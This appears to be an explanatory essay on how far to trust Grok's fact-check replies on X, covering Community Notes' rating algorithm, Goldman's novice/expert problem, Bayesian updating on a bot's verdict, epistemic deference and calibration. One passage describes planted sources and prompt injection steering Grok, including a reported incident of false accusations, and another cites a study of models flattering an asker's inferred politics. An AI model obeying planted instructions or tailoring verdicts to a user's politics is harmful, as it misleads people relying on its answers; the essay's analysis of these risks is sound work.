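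The usual question, "@grok is this true?", doesn't state the user's view, and Grok doesn't seem to favor the user's doubts. People presumably tag the bot mostly under posts they doubt, yet its clear verdicts in Wack and Warren's sample split almost evenly between true and false. Grok has also changed its answer for good reason. In July 2025 it said a video of a car ramming a scooter was from Uttar Pradesh, then corrected itself after a journalist from Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, replied that the video was from Jammu and attached the police statement. A reversal after new evidence deserves more trust than one after a user has only insisted.

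Because the exchange is public, bystanders can check whether the question was neutral, but they can't see everything that might affect the answer. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) told six leading models that the person asking was a conservative Republican, and the share of answers closer to Democrats' views fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. Those were mostly questions of opinion. But if X's personalisation of Grok extends to public threads, the asker's politics could affect the reply even to a neutrally worded question.

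### Material that somebody planted

People who want a bot to repeat a falsehood can put it where the bot will search. Tommaso Canetta, a fact-checker at the Italian project Pagella Politica, told DW that Russian disinformation had polluted the material language models draw on. Grok also searches posts on X, where anyone can easily repeat a claim from many accounts. It can mistake a joke for a fact, too. In July 2025 xAI said that when users asked Grok for its surname, it searched the web and picked up a viral meme about itself. xAI responded by instructing Grok, in a passage Willison quotes, not to trust outside sources on its own identity, but that instruction doesn't cover claims about a city.

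Planted text can also contain instructions that the model treats as commands, which is called prompt injection. In August 2026 Grok posted false accusations against Musk and then attributed them to a "prompt-injection glitch", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). A chatbot's explanation of its own errors is weak evidence of their cause, but these accusations can't have served Grok's owner.

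Commands to the bot are sometimes visible higher up in the thread, and an answer that strays from the question is a warning sign. A planted fact is harder to spot, but the resident can open the links to see who published it, and should be wary if every source is a post on X or an unfamiliar site. In January those may be the only sources, but by summer a bot that reads the police table is much harder to mislead.

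### How far to discount the verdict

Suppose a bot rates 75% of false claims "false" and also rates 25% of true claims "false". If the resident starts at a credence of 0.50, the verdict "false" raises her credence that the post is false to 0.75, by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. Now suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the bot would say "false" here whatever the facts, because of an instruction, a leading question or a planted source. It would then say "false" of a false claim with probability 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 = 0.825, and of a true claim with probability 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.475. Her credence should rise only to

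0.825 / (0.825 + 0.475) ≈ 0.63.

| Chance that the bot would say "false" whatever the facts | Credence that the post is false |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 |
| 5% | 0.73 |
| 10% | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.63 |
| 60% | 0.56 |
| 100% | 0.50 |

The direction of the suspected pull matters as much as its size. If there were a 30% chance that the bot would say "true" regardless, both probabilities of hearing "false" would shrink by the same factor, to 0.525 and 0.175, and her credence would stay at 0.75. She therefore doesn't need to discount a verdict that goes against the suspected pull. If the city has a Democratic mayor, for example, a supporter of Trump would probably prefer the doubling to be true, so worries about Musk's influence are no reason to discount "false". If she can't tell which way a 30% pull would go and splits it evenly between "true" and "false", her credence is about 0.68.

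The 30% does not come from a study. The "white genocide" replies lasted a few hours, and even a full day of them would affect only about 0.3% of a year's replies if replies were spread evenly. But nobody knows how common quieter changes like the one in February 2025 are, so the figure has to be a judgement on the subjects they might affect. She should also avoid discounting the record twice for the same bias. If checkers compiled the record from replies on the same subject, to similar questions and under the same instructions, the 75% and 25% already reflect any steady bias, and she should use them as they stand.

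## Handle claims with no agreed answer

Any record of a bot's accuracy depends on somebody deciding which of its past answers were right. For claims about crime, scorers would probably use police figures. But suppose the man who wrote the crime post says the police leave crimes out of their table to protect the mayor. If he is right, a bot that always repeated the table would get a perfect score while misleading everyone who asked. So the resident can't use the score to choose between him and Grok unless she already trusts the police figures, which are most of what he disputes.

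Scoring a bot against professional fact-checkers is circular in the same way. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) cites a 2019 survey in which about half of Americans thought fact-checkers were biased, Republicans much more often than Democrats. A bot's high rate of agreement with PolitiFact gives people who hold that view no reason to trust the bot.

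### A novice between two experts

Goldman (2001) discusses a general form of this problem in *Experts*. A novice either has no opinions about a subject or is not confident enough in her opinions to rely on them, and two supposed experts contradict each other. Goldman asks whether she can have good grounds for trusting one expert over the other without becoming an expert herself, and he considers five kinds of evidence she might use.

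She can listen to their arguments, but most of the premises will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning she can't tell whether they are true. She may still notice that one expert answers every piece of the other's evidence and gets no answers back, which is some sign of greater expertise. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. A chatbot can write a fluent rebuttal of almost anything in under a minute, so the resident would learn little by watching Grok win an argument with the poster.

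She can also ask which side other experts take, or look at credentials, which Goldman treats as another form of agreement because established experts award them. Either way, she has to trust more experts. The number of people who agree can mislead her, because a guru's devoted followers all agree with him but give her no more evidence than his word alone.

Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Evidence about interests is most useful when only one side has a motive, but in the crime case the police, the poster and Grok's owner may all have one.

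Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, but relying on them looks circular, since she seems to need expert knowledge to judge the experts' past answers. His solution is that a statement only experts can assess at one time may be easy for anyone to check at another. Hardly anyone in 2000 could have worked out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anybody there can look up and see. A novice who watches someone's predictions keep coming true can infer that the person knows something she doesn't, even if she has no idea how.

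### Settled neighbours and late answers

The resident and the poster may still agree on many claims close to the disputed one, such as the number of murders in a year when the local paper named every victim. She could score Grok on those. But Grok may do much better on them than on last year's total, because old, settled facts are widely repeated online. It might also be biased only on claims that are still in dispute.

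A better test uses settled claims, some with answers that favor one side and some with answers that favor the other. Suppose 50 have answers that flatter the mayor and 50 have answers that embarrass the mayor, and Grok gets 45 of the flattering ones right but only 30 of the embarrassing ones. That gap of 30 percentage points is nearly four standard errors, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The resident would then have a reason to discount "false" on the crime post, even if nobody had settled whether the post was true. She could conclude less from an even score, because a company can change how its bot handles one current subject without affecting its answers about old ones.

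She could also wait, as Goldman's eclipse example suggests. Grok's January verdicts about the previous year's crime can be checked in summer. Goldman points out that a correct answer is more impressive when there were many possible wrong ones. Rating a claim that crime doubled "false" is easy because doublings are rare. Saying in January that violent crime had risen by about a tenth would be much harder to get right by luck, so it is worth asking the bot for a number. By the time she can check enough answers, though, the company may have replaced the model that gave them.

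Waiting also works only if both sides accept whatever is supposed to settle the matter. DiResta, in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, describes a rumour from June 2026 that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 votes. Anyone could verify that the claim was false, and contributors wrote about fifty notes to correct it. X displayed none of them because the raters couldn't agree on the facts.

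### Ratings that need both sides

Community Notes is meant to avoid giving either side's experts the last word. In its early version, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", so a large enough group could publish any note it liked. On 28 February 2022 the platform switched to a method that favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), which uses the system's original name, describes this method.

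The software starts from a huge, mostly empty grid of notes and raters, in which "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. (Contributors can now also choose "somewhat helpful", which counts as 0.5.) It leaves out notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who have rated fewer than ten notes. Then it looks for numbers that reproduce the ratings as closely as possible with the formula

*r̂* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ.

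Here *r̂* is the predicted rating of note *n* by user *u*, *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how lenient the user is. The numbers *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the user and the note on a single line of viewpoints, and their product is positive when both are on the same side. The software infers these positions from who has rated which notes alike, without labels for who is on the left or right. Engineers call this technique matrix factorisation because it rebuilds a large grid by multiplying short lists of numbers. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the helpfulness that viewpoint and leniency don't explain, and X uses it to decide whether to display the note.

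While fitting the numbers, the software also penalizes large ones. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each *i* and of *μ*, but only 0.03 times the square of each *f*, so the software attributes praise to shared viewpoint where possible. Suppose that *μ* is 0.4, all raters are equally lenient (*i*ᵤ = 0), and 100 people at viewpoint +1 all rate a note helpful. The note's own numbers must then add up to the remaining 0.6. The penalty is smallest when *f*ₙ = 0.5 and *i*ₙ = 0.1. This *i*ₙ is well below the 0.40 that a note needs for display, although every rating was favourable. If 100 people at viewpoint −1 also rate the note helpful, viewpoint no longer explains the praise. Then *f*ₙ falls to 0, *i*ₙ rises to about 0.6, and X displays the note.

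Notes that score −0.08 or less get the status "not helpful", and those in between need more ratings. All these results are provisional. The software next removes raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, and contributors whose own notes did badly. In the 2022 data, this removed about half of all raters. It then fits the model again to get the final statuses. X has since added further models and checks, but *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports that each still places people on one line.

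People on both sides of a disputed claim have rated a displayed note helpful, which makes it an attractive reference standard, but both sides can share a mistake. Evidence that the notes are accurate runs into the original circularity, because it relies on judges whom one side may distrust. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that medical professionals rated 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 accurate, but this won't persuade someone who distrusts medical professionals. The same paper warns that notes often rely on professional fact-checkers. Bertani and colleagues had ten evaluators judge 80 notes from before the 2022 change and 80 from after it. The later notes scored higher on average, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

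A bigger problem is that the resident will seldom find a note. Bertani and colleagues cite earlier work in which only about 13% of posts with a written note had one displayed, on average 26 hours after the post. Wack and Warren found that 84.4% of the posts in their Grok sample had no note of any kind. Of the 968 with a displayed note, only 55 had it before somebody first asked Grok. Among posts about crime, law and safety, 3.7% had a displayed note.

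The gaps are largest on subjects where people most need an agreed standard. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model on 212.9 million ratings and found that X had published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud, 7.4% of notes about elections and 6.7% of notes about immigration. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from 13 countries. Before the November 2026 midterms, NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of posts it had identified as spreading false election claims, according to EconoTimes' *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged* (2026).

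People may also disagree about crime claims because they differ in how much they trust institutions. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second line of disagreement among raters, largely separate from left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that also hardly divided raters on the second line and 11.7% of those that divided them most on it. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse. Still, a note that corrects the crime post with a police table will convince only people who trust the police to count crimes accurately, and the present system can't record that kind of disagreement separately.

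X never displays notes that call a post accurate, although contributors wrote 2,981 of them on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample. The resident therefore cannot learn from a displayed note that a post is right. The lack of a note is almost no evidence of truth either, because X displayed one on only 7.0% of the posts that Grok rated false and 1.6% of those it rated true.

Organised groups can also get notes removed. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* reports that a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note "not helpful", and the note lost its helpful status about a day later. Since late 2025, AI accounts have written some of the notes, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. People still rate these notes, but anyone who scores Grok against them may be comparing one language model with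 another.

### Count, baseline and blame

Splitting a disputed claim into parts often helps more than looking for a judge of the whole. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes assessing an issue yourself from assessing the people who testify about it, and calls the first extremely unpromising for a novice. That is true of a dispute in epidemiology, but part of the crime post is arithmetic, which the resident can check without an expert once she has the figures.

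If the poster means that violent crime doubled and that the mayor is to blame, the claim combines a count, a choice of baseline and a judgement about blame.

| Part | What the resident has to ask | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Count | How many violent crimes were there? | The police table, checked against sources outside the police |
| Baseline | Compared with which year, and in total or per head? | Nothing, but a speaker can state the choice openly |
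| Blame | Did the mayor's decisions cause the rise, and were they wrong? | Comparisons with similar cities help with the cause; no data settle the rest |

With the invented figures from earlier, the police recorded 3,100 violent crimes in one year and 3,380 in the next, a rise of 9%. The poster's distrust of the police matters less here than it seems. Suppose the police recorded half of all violent crimes in the earlier year, so the true number was 6,200. For the true number to double to 12,400, the share they recorded would have to fall from 50% to about 27% in a single year. A drop that large should show up in other data, such as hospital admissions for gunshot and stab wounds, which the two of them can check without first agreeing on whether the police are honest.

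The answer can depend on the baseline even when every number is correct. If the police recorded 1,700 violent crimes five years earlier, violent crime has almost exactly doubled since then. If the city's population grew from 500,000 to 515,000 last year, the rise per head was about 6%. None of these comparisons is always the right one. A reply of "false" is right if the claim is that violent crime doubled last year, but would be wrong if the claim is that it doubled in five years, so the resident should ask Grok for the yearly counts and compare them herself.

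Splitting a claim into parts also shows that some sources only appear to conflict. Wack and Warren classed 37.4% of the displayed notes on posts that Grok had rated true as being about framing, missing context, outdated information or side details. In those cases, Grok and the note could both be right. Readers don't always separate the parts either. Wojcik and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.45) between calling a post accurate and agreeing with its main claim, and a weaker one (0.29) among people who had seen a note. They suspect that people who accept a correction may still call the post accurate because they think it expresses a larger truth. The poster might do the same with the 9% figure if the city feels less safe to him.

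### Taking a moral view on a bot's word

Part of the question about blame is whether crime would have risen less under another policy. That is a factual question about cause, but nobody can rerun the year to check, and waiting won't settle it as it settles the count. The other part is whether the mayor did something wrong, for instance by cutting patrols to pay for housing.

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should believe a moral claim because someone else said so. Alison Hills, who argues against doing so, imagines Eleanor, who wonders whether eating meat is wrong. Instead of thinking it through, Eleanor asks a trustworthy friend, who says it is, and she believes it. Most people find this odder than taking a friend's word for a train time. Hills allows that Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but argues that she lacks moral understanding because she can't explain why it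 is wrong or work out what follows for a slightly different case.

Optimists reply that some people are better judges of some moral questions. In Karen Jones's example, Peter is bad at noticing when an applicant for a room in his cooperative house is sexist. The women he lives with are good at it, so he does better by taking their word. David Enoch adds that when a wrong decision would harm other people, refusing to defer to a more reliable judge puts those people at extra risk so that you can think for yourself.

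The optimists seem right about Peter, but their argument doesn't carry over easily to Grok. Peter has evidence that his housemates judge well, partly because he has seen how some of the people they warned him about behaved. The resident has no comparable record for Grok on whether mayors should put patrols before housing, and to score its answers she would need to settle the moral questions that she and the poster disagree about. She could test it on settled moral questions, such as whether slavery was wrong, but nearly any bot would pass. Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment suggests that the verdict might also reflect what Grok has inferred about her politics. So even if she is an optimist, she has little reason to change her view of the mayor because of Grok's.

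Pessimists object only to taking the conclusion on trust, and most welcome advice. Grok could tell the resident how much the patrol cuts saved, what happened in cities that made similar cuts, and what critics and defenders of the mayor say. She can check the figures like any others and judge the arguments herself. If she concludes that the mayor was wrong, she can explain why to her neighbour.

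## Turn the verdict into a degree of belief

Once the resident has separated the count of crimes from the argument about blame, she can ask how much a verdict of "false" should change her credence that violent crime doubled. That depends as much on how likely the claim was before she asked as on Grok's record. Two readers who agree about how reliable Grok is can therefore rationally end up with very different credences after the same reply.

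### Prior odds and the likelihood ratio

Let *F* mean that the claim is false, *T* that it is true, and *v* that the bot gives a particular verdict. Bayes' rule is

P(*F* | *v*) = P(*v* | *F*) · P(*F*) / P(*v*).

P(*F*) is the reader's credence that the claim is false before the verdict, P(*F* | *v*) is her credence afterwards, and P(*v* | *F*) is how often the bot gives this verdict on false claims. Writing the same rule for *T* and dividing one equation by the other gets rid of P(*v*):

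P(*F* | *v*) / P(*T* | *v*) = P(*F*) / P(*T*) × P(*v* | *F*) / P(*v* | *T*).

When a bot rates a claim "false", the new odds that the claim is false equal the old odds times the verdict's likelihood ratio, which depends only on the bot. This ratio is how many times more probable the verdict is if the claim is false than if it is true. A bot that rates 75% of false claims and 25% of true claims "false" has a ratio of 3.

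| Credence that the claim is false, before | Odds before | Odds after "false" | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 3 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 9 to 1 | 27 to 1 | 0.96 |

In the top row, 100 of 1,000 claims are false. The bot rates 75 of those "false", but also 225 of the 900 true claims, so only 75 of its 300 "false" verdicts (25%) are right. When a bot is right 75% of the time, its "false" verdict on a particular claim is 75% likely to be right only for a reader who started at 0.50.

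The ratio of 3 is a guess. If Grok is right 68% of the time on true and false claims alike, the ratio is about 2.1, and the range of 52% to 85% around that estimate gives ratios from 1.1 to 5.7. A reader who starts at 0.50 would end up between 0.52 and 0.85. One who starts at 0.90 would end up between 0.91 and 0.98, so the uncertainty about Grok's accuracy hardly affects her belief.

### Separate error rates for "true" and "false"

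A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of error a bot tends to make. Suppose two bots each get 80 right in a test of 50 true and 50 false claims. The first rates 48 of the false claims "false", but also 18 of the true ones. The second rates 32 of the false claims "false", and 2 of the true ones. If a reader starts with a credence of 0.50 that a claim is false, a "false" verdict should raise it to 0.73 if it comes from the first bot and 0.94 if it comes from the second. For "true" verdicts and credence that the claim is true, the two figures swap. We can't calculate a likelihood ratio from NPR's test, because every story in it was false.

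Wack and Warren collected data that allow a rough estimate of both rates for Grok. They took 200 requests from each of its "true", "false" and "mixed" verdicts and had Perplexity's search model judge the central claim of each post. Where Perplexity could decide, it confirmed 149 of 177 "true" verdicts and 142 of 178 "false" ones. It also found the central claim accurate in 100 of 167 posts that Grok had rated "mixed". Scaling those results to the mix of verdicts that Grok actually gives produces these rates:

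| Grok's verdict | Share of accurate posts that get it | Share of inaccurate posts that get it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "True" | 63% | 14% | 4.4 for accurate |
| "False" | 14% | 68% | 4.7 for inaccurate |
| "Mixed" | 22% | 18% | 1.2 for accurate |

On this estimate, Grok errs about equally often in both directions. A "mixed" verdict is very weak evidence that the main point of the post is right, so a reader who treats it as a mild "false" adjusts their belief in the wrong direction. But the ratios for "true" and "false" are probably too high, because Perplexity's model can make the same mistakes as Grok, and each shared mistake is counted as a success.

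### The base rate of questioned posts

The starting credence should reflect the base rate, the share of claims of that kind that are true. Two published figures look usable but differ widely. Grok judged 51.4% of the questioned posts in Wack and Warren's sample true, leaving out posts without a clear verdict, while 8% of professional fact-checkers' verdicts were "true". With a likelihood ratio of 3, a "false" verdict gives a credence of 0.74 that the post is false with the first figure as the base rate, and 0.97 with the second.

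Because fact-checkers choose their claims, the 8% is a poor starting point for a post that a random user doubted. The 51.4% comes from the right kind of posts, but it is a share of Grok's verdicts, so it includes Grok's mistakes. A bot that decided each verdict by coin toss would also rate about half of all posts true, whatever the real share.

If the bot rates a share *s* of true claims "true" and a share *e* of false claims "true", and the real base rate is *b*, then its observed share of "true" verdicts is *q* = *bs* + (1 − *b*)*e*. Rearranging gives

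*b* = (*q* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*).

For *s* = 0.75 and *e* = 0.25, an observed 51.4% implies a base rate of about 53%. If the bot accepts false posts more often, with *e* at 0.40, the base rate drops to 33%. If it instead accepts true posts less often, with *s* at 0.60 and *e* at 0.25, the base rate is 75%. The observed share is therefore compatible with most posts being true or most being false, and only evidence from outside the bot can narrow the range.

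Wack and Warren made a correction of this kind, using Perplexity's judgements. When each request was counted separately, Grok's share of "true" verdicts was 46.9%, because the posts it judged false drew more requests. The correction raised that share to 50.2%, with a 95% interval from 46.3% to 54.3%. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes that the two models share.

So about half is a reasonable starting credence for a questioned post that the reader knows nothing about. The resident knows more. If violent crime in her city did not double in any of the past 20 years, Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary doubling and one imaginary ordinary year, gives a credence of 1/22, or about 0.05, that it doubled last year. If people are twice as likely to post about a doubling when it happened as when it didn't, seeing the post should raise her credence to about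 0.09 before she tags the bot. A verdict of "false" would then mostly confirm what she expected, and even "true" would leave her thinking that crime probably had not doubled.

### When the verdict is surprising

If Grok did reply "true", the resident should become somewhat more confident that crime doubled and less confident in Grok. A report is evidence about whether the claim is true and whether the source is reliable, so a reader who knows neither has to update both. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann modelled the two changes together in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares Bovens and Hartmann's model with a rival.

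Say she thinks it equally likely that the bot is 90% accurate and that it is no better than a coin, and she gives the doubling a credence of 0.05. In 10,000 such situations, the bot would affirm the claim 3,200 times:

| | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| The bot is 90% accurate | 225 | 475 |
| The bot is a coin-flipper | 125 | 2,375 |

The claim is true in 350 of the 3,200 cases, so her credence in it rises from 0.05 to 0.11. The bot is the accurate one in 700 of the 3,200, so her credence that it is accurate falls from 0.50 to 0.22. If she had been certain that the bot was 90% accurate, her credence in the claim would have risen to 0.32.

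In Bovens and Hartmann's own model, the good source never errs, so trust in the source falls further. With the same starting numbers, the probability of the claim rises to 0.14 and the probability that the source is the good one falls to 0.09. McGrew objects in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* that hardly any real witness is perfect, and that an imperfect witness is seldom a pure randomiser. Assuming that the good source is right 90% of the time answers the first point. Treating the bad source as a coin-flipper is still unrealistic, since a bad fact-checking bot probably repeats whatever is most common online.

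McGrew also shows that an improbable report does not always make the person who gives it less credible. Suppose a man who tells the truth three times in four announces that ticket 1 has won a fair lottery with 100 tickets. His report raises the probability that ticket 1 won from 0.01 to 0.75, and his credibility doesn't change, because every other number was just as improbable. A witness loses credibility when the report is improbable compared with the alternatives. A neighbour who claims to have met a woman walking a collie called Daisy loses no credibility, but she would lose some if she said Daisy was an elephant. Likewise, a reply that crime doubled should lower our trust in an AI fact-checker, while a reply that the police recorded exactly 3,380 violent crimes should not.

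A precise figure can therefore be much stronger evidence than a bare verdict if the bot's errors are spread over many different figures, but those errors may cluster on one figure. McGrew imagines a lottery announcer whose brother holds ticket 1 and has threatened her to stop her naming any other. If she announces ticket 1, the chance that it won is only about 0.08, but if she announces ticket 2, the chance that ticket 2 won is about 0.83. The same reasoning applies to a bot that tends to give the previous year's total when it is wrong. The resident should doubt a reply of 3,100, the old total, and give much more weight to a different figure.

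Joint updating can leave two people disagreeing about the bot as well as the crime rate, even when both follow the rule. The man who wrote the post may be 95% sure that crime doubled. "False" surprises him, and the same arithmetic lowers his credence that the bot is accurate from 0.50 to 0.22. The resident, who starts at 0.05 on the claim, raises her credence in the bot to 0.63. Merdes and colleagues distinguish judging a source by how well it fits what people already believe from learning from known outcomes, as when doctors compare a pregnancy test with later births. They conclude that neither of the models they examined solves the underlying problem of establishing a source's reliability from its reports alone. The practical remedy is to settle as much as possible about the bot from scored answers before the disputed verdict arrives. If the resident's record had left her 95% sure that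 the bot was accurate, one surprising "true" would lower that only to 0.84.

She should also count the surprising verdict against the bot only once. Her 0.11 belief in the claim already allows for her doubts about the bot. If she first cut her trust in the bot to 0.22 and then used that lower trust to recalculate her belief from the same verdict, she would get 0.07, which is too low. The reduced trust applies to the bot's next answer.

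### Replace your own evidence or add to it

All these calculations add the verdict to the evidence the reader already had. Linda Zagzebski, an American philosopher, thinks this is often the wrong way to respond to somebody who knows better. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) restates her preemption thesis, which holds that an authority's belief gives me a reason that "replaces my other reasons" rather than simply adding to them. She adapted the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Someone is an authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to get the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself. The authority need not be human, and according to a review of her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, she lets an object or even a strategy count as one.

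The main argument for preemption is about track records. Suppose a source is right 90% of the time and I am right 60% of the time. If our errors are independent, we disagree on 42% of questions, and the source is right in six out of seven of those disagreements. If I back my own judgement when we disagree, I am probably swapping a right answer for a wrong one.

Hexsel defends a more precise version in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, building on Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann. If a layperson gives her own evidence any weight, her credence will differ from the authority's. But she has reason to think the authority's credence is more accurate, so she has knowingly moved to a less accurate one. Jennifer Lackey objects that the layperson could follow the authority except when she is sure it is wrong. Hexsel replies that laypeople are often sure of things that are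 false, and that their certainty often comes from ignorance.

That reply is good, but the argument has a gap. The authority's credence may be more accurate than hers alone and still less accurate than the two combined. Combining fails if the authority has already taken her evidence into account, because she would then count it twice. In Constantin and Grundmann's version, she sets her own evidence aside only if she has no reason to believe that the authority ignored it. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks, and depends on whether the authority had her evidence.

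Lackey and others defend the total evidence view, which treats the authority's word as a weighty reason to add to the reader's other reasons. The table uses invented cases to show when each policy gives more accurate credences. Scores are average squared distances between credence and truth, so lower is better. In the left column, the bot is right 90% of the time and the reader 60%, with independent errors. In the right column, the bot is right 68% of the time and the reader knows that only 5% of such claims are true.

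| What the reader does | Strong bot, weak reader | Weak bot, informative base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the verdict at the bot's accuracy | 0.090 | 0.218 |
| Combines it with her own evidence, correctly weighted | 0.089 | 0.046 |
| Combines it, but thinks she is right 80% of the time | 0.101 | not applicable |
| Ignores the bot | 0.240 | 0.048 |

Correctly combining the bot's verdict with your own belief always does at least as well as replacing your belief with the verdict. With the strong bot, though, the gain is tiny, and a reader who overrates her own judgment does worse than one who defers. Preemption, the rule of replacing, is therefore sensible for people who can't judge their own reliability, and many people can't on political subjects. With the weak bot, replacing does much worse than combining. Zagzebski could fairly say that her view doesn't apply there, since a weak bot is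 not an authority for someone with good base rates. The resident has good base rates, at least on whether crime doubled.

Preemption also requires a degree of belief for the reader to adopt, but Grok usually gives only a verdict such as "false". To turn that verdict into a number, the reader needs a base rate, which she has to supply herself.

Lackey's *To preempt or not to preempt* concludes that neither adding nor replacing is right as a general policy. Christoph Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) objects to preemption with the case in which reader and authority already agree. Suppose the resident has read the police table and concluded that crime rose 9%, and Grok then rates the post "false". Strict preemption would have her base the same belief on Grok instead of the table, which is a worse reason for holding it.

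A strong feeling that the verdict is absurd is not in itself evidence against it. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann concludes that seeming outrageous is no reason in itself to reject an expert's judgement. Some absurd-sounding judgements deserve rejection, such as a physician's advice to take 4,000 pills an hour, but others are true. If a rope fits tightly round the equator and somebody adds 12 metres, it will stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, though most people guess that the gap would be tiny. How much the feeling should count in the calculation depends on how often the reader's similar feelings have been right.

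### Lange's conditions for withholding deference

Benjamin Lange applies both views to machines in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025). He grants that the track-record argument looks especially strong for AI, since some systems beat human experts in narrow fields, but he thinks the standard objections to preemption are also stronger. Users may assume that a successful system has already considered whatever they know. A system may shape what its users see, so they can't notice when it has misled them. And a doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained output has no reasons left to work from.

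He therefore proposes treating an AI's output as one contributing reason. He says users should defer by default to a system that has earned it, but withhold or revisit that deference under any of four conditions.

| Condition | The reply about crime |
|---|---|
| The claim lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself | Holds, since nobody has published a record for Grok on local crime |
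| Evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors | Holds to some extent, given the unannounced prompt changes and the errors on breaking news |
| A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees | Depends on what other sources report |
| The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | Holds if the police published new figures this morning and the reply cites none |

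Lange expects few current systems to qualify for deference, and the first condition is enough to disqualify Grok's replies about crime. The conditions work well as a checklist, but they don't quite amount to the view he announces. "Defer unless one of these holds" is preemption with exceptions, and the last exception is nearly the one Constantin and Grundmann already make. The rule also leaves out what the user should do with the output once she has withheld deference. Discarding it would waste evidence. A bot with a likelihood ratio of 2 isn't an authority, but its verdict should still raise a credence from 0.50 to 0.67.

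### What a cited source adds

Merdes and colleagues distinguish between giving someone a conclusion and giving them evidence. If a doctor tells you that you have a disease, she is asking you to accept her conclusion. If she tells you that your blood test shows a raised marker for the disease, you need to trust her only to report the evidence correctly. In a fact-check, "False" is a conclusion, whereas "The police table lists 3,100 violent crimes and then 3,380" is a report of evidence that the resident can weigh for herself.

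Suppose the police table would show a rise of less than half in 95% of years in which crime did not double, and in only 2% of years in which it did. A table showing such a rise then has a likelihood ratio of 47.5, and reading it would raise her credence that the post is false from 0.50 to 0.98. Now suppose she relies on Grok's description without opening the table, and Grok is right 85% of the time about whether the rise was less than half. Grok would then report a small rise in 81.5% of the years without a doubling and 16.4% of the years with one. The ratio falls to about 5, and her credence reaches only 0.83. Opening the table would help her far more than any plausible improvement in Grok.

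Once she has read the table, she should not also multiply by the bot's own ratio. If Grok based its verdict of "false" on the table alone, the verdict gives her no new evidence. It adds something only if Grok also used evidence she hasn't seen, such as hospital figures, and then she would do better to ask for that evidence and weigh it directly.

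## Use the confidence the answer expresses

The calculations so far have treated every "false" alike. But Grok could call the crime post "definitely false" or "probably false", and many chatbots will state their confidence as a percentage if a user asks. If a bot is right more often when it expresses more confidence, the resident can use its confidence to decide how much a particular verdict should change her belief.

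### How to measure calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right at that confidence. If a bot is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence are right, and so on. Nobody can judge this from one answer, because even a calibrated bot gets one in five of its 80% answers wrong. Testers therefore group many answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. These are invented results for a bot that rated 200 posts:

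| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 28 | 56% | 4 points |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 0 points |
| 95% | 50 | 42 | 84% | 11 points |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it is (50 × 4 + 100 × 0 + 50 × 11) / 200, or 3.75 percentage points. The Brier score squares the distance between each answer's stated confidence and its outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and averages the squares, so lower is better. A wrong answer scores 0.90 at 95% confidence and 0.36 at 60%. This bot scores 0.179, and one that always stated 50% would score 0.25.

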